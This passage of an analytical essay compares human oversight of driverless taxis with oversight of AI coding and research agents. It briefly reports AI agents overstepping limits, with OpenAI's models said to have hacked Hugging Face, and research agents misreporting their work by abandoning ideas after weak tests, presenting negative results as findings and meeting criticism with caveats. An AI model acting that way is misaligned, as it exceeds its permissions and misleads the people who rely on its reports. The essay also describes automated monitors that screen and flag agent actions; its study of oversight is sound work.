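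Mindell's defenders could say that these are still niches of a kind, because the companies choose the cities, map the streets and own the cars. Nobody can yet buy a car that drives its owner anywhere while the owner sleeps. But predicting that driverless cars would have these limits is a much weaker forecast than predicting that they would be confined to places like campuses and theme parks.

The bet is still open. The deadline for the reader's private guess passed at the end of 2025, and the fleets are too small for any company to have built 10,000 driverless cars in a year. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would mean adding 12,000 in 2027. The cars would come from more than one manufacturer, so the two sides of the bet would have to agree on whether "a Level 4 car" means a single model. Hyundai alone has said it intends to make tens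 of thousands for Waymo, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*.

Goldman Sachs forecasts that the world's driverless taxi fleet will grow from about 7,000 vehicles in 2025 to about a million in 2030, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*. The reader would probably win even if the fleet reached only about 100,000.

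### Whether the cars are safer

Mindell also asked IEEE Spectrum, "Who has demonstrated a fully autonomous car that is safer?" Waymo now has the best claim to having done so. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

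The analysis is Waymo's own, although it uses police records for the comparison. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers have only a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Tesla's record is much shorter. The company reported no injury crashes in its first 5 million kilometres of driverless taxi service, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026). At Waymo's rate, we would expect only about two in that distance, so having none could be luck.

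Insurance prices support the same conclusion. Pony AI says that insuring one of its newest taxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. So *d* in the break-even condition is probably negative for these cars.

But Mindell also said there was no evidence that removing human judgment would make driving safer. Waymo's figures don't test whether it would, because its cars can get help from remote staff. The figures show that a car with remote staff can be safer than a car with a driver, but not how safe the same car would be without the staff.

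### How a car asks for help

On 3 February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven American companies to ask how their remote staff work. In their replies, the companies explained *remote assistance*, in which a person advises the car's software but doesn't steer.

*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a driverless truck that comes to an unusual road closure. Driverless taxis have the same problem, and Waymo's letter to Markey describes how its cars handle such situations. The software requests help, sometimes even when it could confidently go on alone. An assignment system passes the request to an available agent with the right training, who may answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around the obstacle.

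The car remains in control during the exchange. It compares the suggestion with what its sensors currently detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's published examples, a car waits before taking the suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The exchange takes seconds on average, and the agent then goes back to the pool to wait for another car's request. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an agent answers. If the connection fails, the car looks for a safe place to pull over.

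Waymo's agents are in the loop only when a car won't move until they answer. They aren't on the loop in the usual sense, because they don't watch particular cars for mistakes. At May Mobility, a smaller company, agents approve any manoeuvre outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, so they are in the loop for those manoeuvres.

*Remote driving* is different because a person controls the car's movement directly. According to Tesla's letter, its staff may do this as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. This lets Tesla move a badly placed car without sending someone to fetch it.

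The speed limit makes sense because a remote driver sees the road late. With a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction, a car going 10 miles an hour travels 1.3 metres between recording something on camera and receiving a command, even if the driver reacts instantly. At 65 miles an hour it travels almost 9 metres.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving on the road, but it has a tool that comes close. If a car stops in a traffic lane on a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. Waymo says its staff have used the tool only in training.

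### How many cars each person looks after

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Each week the fleet drove over four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides.

The ratio of 43 cars per agent overstates how many moving cars each agent supports, because some of the fleet is always charging, parked or in for repairs. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, four million miles a week means about 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 23 per agent. The ratio also leaves out the cleaners, mechanics, depot staff and roadside crews. In its letter, Waymo calls the agents "a relatively small portion" of the staff who support the fleet.

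Staffing figures for Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its taxi service, depend heavily on which workers are counted. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Both figures could be right, because the first included many workers who never gave advice to a car.

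Waymo's remote staff add little to the cost of a ride. If each of the 70 agents cost $25 an hour, they would add about 74 cents, and the true figure is probably lower because half of them work in the Philippines. Waymo earns $15 to $17 a ride, according to City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It*. It has more to gain from filling its cars than from cutting remote staff. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports from state data that the cars have no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California.

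An average also understates peak demand for remote staff. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars requested confirmation at the same time, and some blocked the road while they waited. If 1,000 cars each need an answer that takes 30 seconds, and 70 agents are working, the last car waits about seven minutes. To avoid such delays, a company has to employ more people than it needs on an ordinary afternoon or change the software so that cars request help less often.

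### China's ratio, set by rule

In China, the law initially determined the number of remote staff. The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require trained safety staff to ride in autonomous vehicles, but let driverless taxis use remote monitoring instead. Companies also need the local government's approval, according to a news report on Ximalaya.

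According to a market newsletter quoted by Human Progress, regulators long required about one remote worker for every three cars, out of concern for safety and for the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. The concern for jobs is close to Crootof and colleagues' "warm body" role, except that the rule protected jobs mainly by making driverless taxis more expensive.

The requirement has since loosened. Pony.ai had 20 cars per remote worker in early 2025, according to the same newsletter, and now has 30, according to Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026). If all 2,768 of its taxis were on the road at once, it would need 923 people on duty at the old ratio of three cars per worker, and about 92 at the current ratio.

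The job is also becoming more formal. In January 2025 a research institute of China's transport ministry drafted an industry standard for how remote safety officers should work (中国交通运输协会, *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范 编制说明*, 2025). Chinese safety officers are supposed to monitor the cars, whereas Waymo's agents wait for requests, so Pony.ai's figure of 30 and Waymo's 43 don't measure quite the same work.

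Smaller remote teams haven't made the Chinese companies profitable. Pony.ai says its taxis in Guangzhou and Shenzhen each earn more than they cost to run, but the company still made an operating loss of $68.7 million in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence expects Pony.ai and WeRide to keep losing money until 2028, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *研究：Robotaxi利用率不及美国 小马智行等料持续亏损*. Profit per car leaves out most of the development cost, *F*. The companies removed the drivers before the change had paid for itself because they expect to spread that cost over a much larger fleet.

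### What the companies wouldn't tell Markey

All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey), which draws on the companies' letters and on follow-up questions in March. Waymo called the figure a trade secret but said that requests per mile had fallen materially as its software improved.

Waymo's staffing figures only loosely limit estimates of how often its remote agents help. If the agents were busy half the time and took 30 seconds over each answer, they would give about 1.8 answers per ride. If they were busy 5% of the time, they would give one answer every six rides. Passengers would depend on remote staff far more in the first case than in the second, and the public can't tell which is closer to the truth.

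The companies were a little more open about *latency*, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the agent. A dash means Markey's office gives no figure.

| Company | Usual delay, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | – |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
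| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 from abroad | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance. The driving figure is hard to apply to assistance, because an agent takes seconds to read and answer a request, and an extra tenth of a second in transmission makes little difference. Tesla's refusal is more troubling than the longer delay for Waymo's agents in the Philippines, because Tesla's staff can drive the cars remotely.

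A better reason for concern is a case the National Transportation Safety Board investigated, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an agent. Other investigators were already examining several episodes in which Waymo cars drove improperly near stopped school buses in Austin. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said that new software had addressed the problem but had not completely fixed it, because every situation with a bus is different, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

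The companies had all assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when staff suggest a path, since the car can detect a cyclist in the way. It is much less plausible when the car sends staff a question it can't resolve itself, because it then has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Remote staff can therefore cause accidents as well as prevent them. The public figures don't show how often they do either, so we can't apply the fifth test, whether people improve the outcome.

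### Whether a remote assistant is a driver

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks the companies are playing down what remote assistants do. His *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) describes a case in San Francisco in which an assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, which led to a mishap involving a crossing vehicle that had the right of way. Nobody was seriously hurt. Koopman argues that whoever decides to enter a junction against a red light is usually the driver, so anyone whose input directly causes a mishap is in some sense driving.

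Waymo replied to similar criticism at a Senate hearing in February 2026. It said the car "is always in charge of the dynamic driving task" (the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking and watching the road) and that an assistant's guidance is "just one additional input". Koopman points out in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the accelerator pedal is also just one input.

Koopman's definition is too broad to separate a driver from other people who influence a car. A road worker who waves a car into the path of a lorry has caused a crash without driving the car. Advice is also easier to overrule than a press on a pedal. But Waymo's definition makes the software responsible for a decision that depended on a person's answer, and nobody can fine or sue software.

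The dispute is therefore mostly about who should answer for mistakes. Koopman doesn't want all the blame to fall on "semi-disposable" assistants, especially if they live outside the country where the crash happened. They would be convenient moral crumple zones, in Elish's sense, with even less control over the car than Uber's safety driver had.

Koopman expects people to remain involved throughout this decade and probably the next because machine learning fails in rare situations, which is the reliability explanation. He also gives the cost explanation, that the business can still work if supervision costs less than the companies save by removing drivers from the cars. In his account, institutions are needed only to decide what the staff are liable for, not to explain why they are there.

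### What the law requires, and what companies would do anyway

No federal standard governs remote assistance in the United States, but the federal regulator granted an exemption to Zoox, whose taxis have no steering wheel. Zoox states in its letter that the exemption expressly permits remote guidance. California's rules on testing driverless cars go further and require a communication link to a remote operator. Zoox also cites a section of those rules on how companies must train such operators.

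Some countries require a responsible person more directly. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the car off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. In Japan, *限定地域での無人自動運転移動サービスにおいて旅客自動車運送事業者が安全性・利便性を確保するためのガイドライン*, a 2019 guideline from the transport ministry (MLIT), called for operators to make driverless services as safe as those with a driver on board, and provided for remote monitoring until the technology and the law were ready.

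Texas required much less. A 2017 state law let driverless cars run without a human operator and counted the owner of the driving system as the operator for traffic offences. Tesla and Aurora ran driverless vehicles there before Texas tightened its rules in 2026. Both companies employed remote staff, with some of Aurora's based in Coppell, Texas.

If embedding by rule explains the remote staff, there should be more of them where the rules are stricter, which is the second test. The Texas companies show that operators want some remote staff whether or not a rule requires them. We can't tell whether stricter states have more agents per car, because no company publishes its staffing by state and Waymo's agents answer requests from a common pool.

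China provides better evidence for the institutional explanation. Pony.ai went from one person for every three cars, the ratio regulators wanted, to one for every 30. The rule can account for much of the old staffing because it applied however good the cars were. But Pony.ai's software also improved over those years, and cost or reliability explains why the company kept a remote staff after the rule loosened.

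The first test is whether the number of people per machine falls as fleets grow. It has fallen at Pony.ai, and Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile. Both trends count against a fixed human role, but they fit the cost and reliability explanations equally well, since the cars improved as the fleets grew. Waymo's expansion will provide a clearer figure. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 467 agents on duty. Needing far fewer would be consistent with most of the work being to handle situations that engineers haven't yet automated.

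The fourth test, what the remaining people do, has a mixed result. Most requests to Waymo's agents concern odd obstacles, unclear scenes or whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Better software and sensors could take over this work. Tesla similarly hopes to avoid sending someone to close a door that a passenger left open. According to Huxiu, staff can remotely close the doors of its new two-seat taxi, the Cybercab.

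Waymo also has an Event Response Team that deals with collisions, talks to passengers and police, arranges towing and collects the information regulators require. Safer cars would give the team fewer crashes to handle, but police would still want to speak to someone from the company after each one.

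## AI agents in software and research: cheap execution, human review

A company needs little more than a subscription to have AI write its software, whereas to run driverless taxis it has to buy cars and satisfy regulators. This is because anyone may legally write most programs, and the price of AI at a given level of ability has fallen fast. We can therefore look at software to see what people still do when neither the cost of execution nor licensing requirements do much to keep them involved.

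This section covers AI agents that can write files and run commands. Much of the newest evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell these agents and report on their own use of them.

### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig, then had AI agents translate it into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works for Anthropic, and that he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the translation.

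Sumner set the aim himself, and Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, quotes him as being "tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes in Bun". He ran four workflows at once for the main translation, each with 16 copies of Claude, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The 64 agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Two AI reviews looked for faults in each set of changes before the agents saved it. The translated program didn't compile at first, and Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors. Sumner monitored the run, banning slow commands and regrouping the agents when they made too little progress.

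The project took 11 days, used about 50 workflows and produced over a million lines of Rust, according to *The Rustification of Bun*, a forum post. It cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thought a small team would have needed a year to do it by hand. If that team had four engineers who each cost $250,000 a year, it would have cost $1 million, about six times as much.

Sumner can't have read all of the new code closely in that time. At 300 lines an hour, a million lines would take about 3,300 hours, and at $125 an hour the reading would cost over $400,000, well over twice as much as the writing. He could manage without a close reading partly because the old program served as a reference for what the new one should do, which a new product would not have. By 19 July Willison had found the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that it was running on millions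 of devices.

### When reviewers fell behind

A translation run by an expert at the company that makes the model is close to a best case. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers more ordinary work at a mid-sized software company, which supplied its records but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. Output was measured in *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the main program.

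The researchers tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI tools had written about 90% of the changes.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

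Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. He et al. compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate was 1.46 times. Some other methods gave lower estimates. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The changes also got larger, so it is unlikely that developers just split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

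The company's total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 changes in the earlier period, there were about 310 in the later one. The number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to roughly 210, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to roughly 100. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month.

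Engineers' attention cost the company more than the AI did. Its spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, which would buy less than nine hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author.

Lighter review caused no obvious drop in quality. The company accepted nearly the same share of changes as before and did not have to undo a larger share. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. An automated reviewer that lets bad code through could also keep the acceptance rate high.

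### More code than releases

Across the industry, only part of the output reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents to 180%.

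These developers had only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study in September. Quartz (2026), covering the May version, reports 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases with the latest tools. Most of the gain in execution, measured by commits, therefore does not carry through to delivery, measured by releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort is 0.25. This means that when AI effort becomes 1% cheaper relative to human effort, producers increase the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 0.25%. A standard formula with this elasticity is

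*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *Y* is output, *A* is AI effort, *H* is human effort and the equal weights are invented. If both kinds of effort start at 1 and AI effort rises to 2.8, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26% as long as human effort stayed the same.

The estimate describes how companies worked when the data were collected, and automated review could ease the limit. Human code review has also become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing the code takes half the time needed for a change, even instant writing would only double the pace.

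Automating review wouldn't remove every limit, though. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four marketplaces but no increase in total usage, possibly because people already have as many apps as they have time for.

### What users stop approving

Under its original settings, Claude Code needed the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions to see how much independence people gave their agents. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, use of automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

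Experienced users were therefore moving from in the loop to on the loop. Anthropic saw "a steady accumulation of trust" in the gradual change, but acknowledged that some users may just have been adjusting a default they disliked, according to The Greek Courier's repost, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The extra interruptions don't prove that experienced users watched more closely, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and have to interrupt it instead.

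A later experiment separates trust from habit more clearly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, which could reflect either sensible trust or habit, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic also paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

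Trust in the agent might justify skipping a request, but it's a poor reason to approve an obviously dangerous command. Most of the testers who approved it had probably stopped reading, a habit they had learned because the approval system prompted them so often about things that didn't matter.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers stopped 143, and the check had missed only six of those. Adding a tester to the check would therefore have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

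Even quick approvals are expensive at that rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approval takes five seconds of a developer's time at $100 an hour, and that one request in 10,000 is dangerous. The company would spend about $1,400 on approvals for every dangerous command, and about $240,000 for every dangerous command that only the developer stopped. It might still pay for approvals where a single command could destroy a production database, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

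Anthropic had a commercial reason to favour the automated check, which lets customers run its agents for longer. The testers also had less at stake than a developer at work because the code wasn't theirs. A developer who knows the system might do better than 13.6%, but probably not after a hundred requests in one afternoon.

When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual requests. Plans come up less often and concern what the agent should do, and users know what they want while the agent doesn't. Plans may also contain more mistakes, but users evidently read them.

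### Agents in the research laboratory

Research is harder to hand over because nobody knows the right answer in advance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that staff still choose what to study and which findings to follow up, and make the final decision on expanding, halting or releasing a system. Agents do much of the work between those decisions. In mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, whereas before June they ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

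Over the previous six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to classify these tasks and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The figure also includes both researchers who rescued a stuck agent and researchers who changed their minds about the experiment. Only the rescues are evidence for the reliability explanation, because a change of mind is tasking.

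OpenAI adds that very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning. That is weak evidence about who does the planning, because choosing a research direction may take two sentences and the code to test it may take thousands of lines.

Execution can be expensive here too. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000, which is probably more than most of them earn in a day. Fortune (2026) reports that most researchers use agents "more sparingly and hesitantly" than the few who run many at once.

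Anthropic has published a similar measure of its own research and development. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work reached the next level, with no person in the loop.

The supervision is mostly automated. About 30,000 agents worked on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Software screened every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. This count excludes anything staff noticed while working with the agents.

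Outside researchers Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the questions behind two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

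The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the project's collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would fail at the engineering. But the original authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Within ten hours, the agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and they then presented the negative results as findings. Each finished with more than half its AI budget unspent.

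The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiment, and they had trouble telling fatal complaints from minor ones.

The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the same questions themselves. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had also argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that people would keep specifying and supervising the work, so the result supports a view they already held. The researchers did repeat one experiment with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar failures. The test shows that mid-2026 agents couldn't replace the researchers on these questions, but newer models may do better.

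### Why a person still checks

People check an agent's work because it may be wrong, a reason that falls under the reliability explanation. Unauthorised actions have given people more reason to check. OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 and expanded its monitoring after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The work needs checking because it may contain errors, but whether a person has to check it depends on whether software can do so well enough at a lower price. Software apparently can for commands in Claude Code, and it can do part of the job for research papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that three AI reviewers criticised 83% of the same parts of a paper as a human panel, but made about 46% of the same specific criticisms. Of the points that only the AI raised, 82% were correct, so the AI was useful as an additional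 reviewer.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that after a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, 54% of those surveyed found the AI reviews useful, but 49% said the AI had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught. Since nobody has fully automated this kind of checking, conferences would need human reviewers even if they didn't care who was responsible for the decision.

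Accountability is a separate reason for human review, and the only one of these that would still apply if neither the agent nor the checker made mistakes. A manager can ask an employee why a change went through, and can dismiss that employee, but can do neither to a program. However, accountability alone requires very little work, because a person can accept responsibility for a change in two seconds by pressing a button.

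At the company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers approved about half of the changes without comment. Some may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, while others may only have supplied their names. The company later let software approve some changes, so it evidently didn't think every change needed a human reviewer to be accountable for it.

People can also take responsibility for the rules an agent follows rather than for each action. When Anthropic made its automated check the default for individuals and small teams, it initially left the check optional for large companies so that their administrators could examine it. An administrator who turns it on replaces thousands of approvals with one decision.

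### Fewer people for each change

On the first test, the number of people per machine has fallen quickly in software. Within a few months, OpenAI's agents went from working less than its researchers to working three times as much. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell by 21 percentage points. There was no licence or staffing rule to prevent this. As with the taxis, the decline fits both the cost and the reliability explanations, because the models were improving at the same time.

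The fourth test, what the remaining people do, gives a more informative answer.

| Work | Tasking | Execution | Monitoring | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting Bun | Sumner | Claude | Sumner and AI reviewers | Anthropic ships the result in Claude Code |
| Changes at the company told to double its output | Managers and developers | Mostly AI tools | Developers | Automated and human reviewers, often both |
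| Research at OpenAI | Researchers and managers | Agents and researchers | Researchers and automated monitors | People judge the results and decide what to deploy |
| The two research papers | The original authors | Claude | The agent itself, with three interventions by staff | The original authors grade the result |

People set the aim in every row, as embedding by purpose predicts. They also judge the result in most rows, but the institutional explanation can't account for all of that work, because much of it is finding errors.

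The cost explanation predicted that people would be left handling rare events, as Waymo's remote agents mostly do. Code review, by contrast, is routine work that grows with the amount of code AI agents write. People kept it because writing code became cheap before checking it did, and they are now losing the routine part. The remaining work looks more like that of Sumner or OpenAI's managers, who decide what is worth doing and whether the outcome is good enough.

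The fifth test is whether the remaining people improve the outcome, which depends on where in the process they are. The testers who approved commands added almost nothing to the automated check. But the original authors rejected papers that would have misled readers, and a lenient AI reviewer had recommended accepting early drafts.

Code reviewers are somewhere in between, and nobody has measured where. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes as human review decreased. The reviews it gave up may have been catching little, or the faults may not have surfaced yet. It could find out by having experienced reviewers check a random sample of the changes that only software had checked and counting the serious defects they found.
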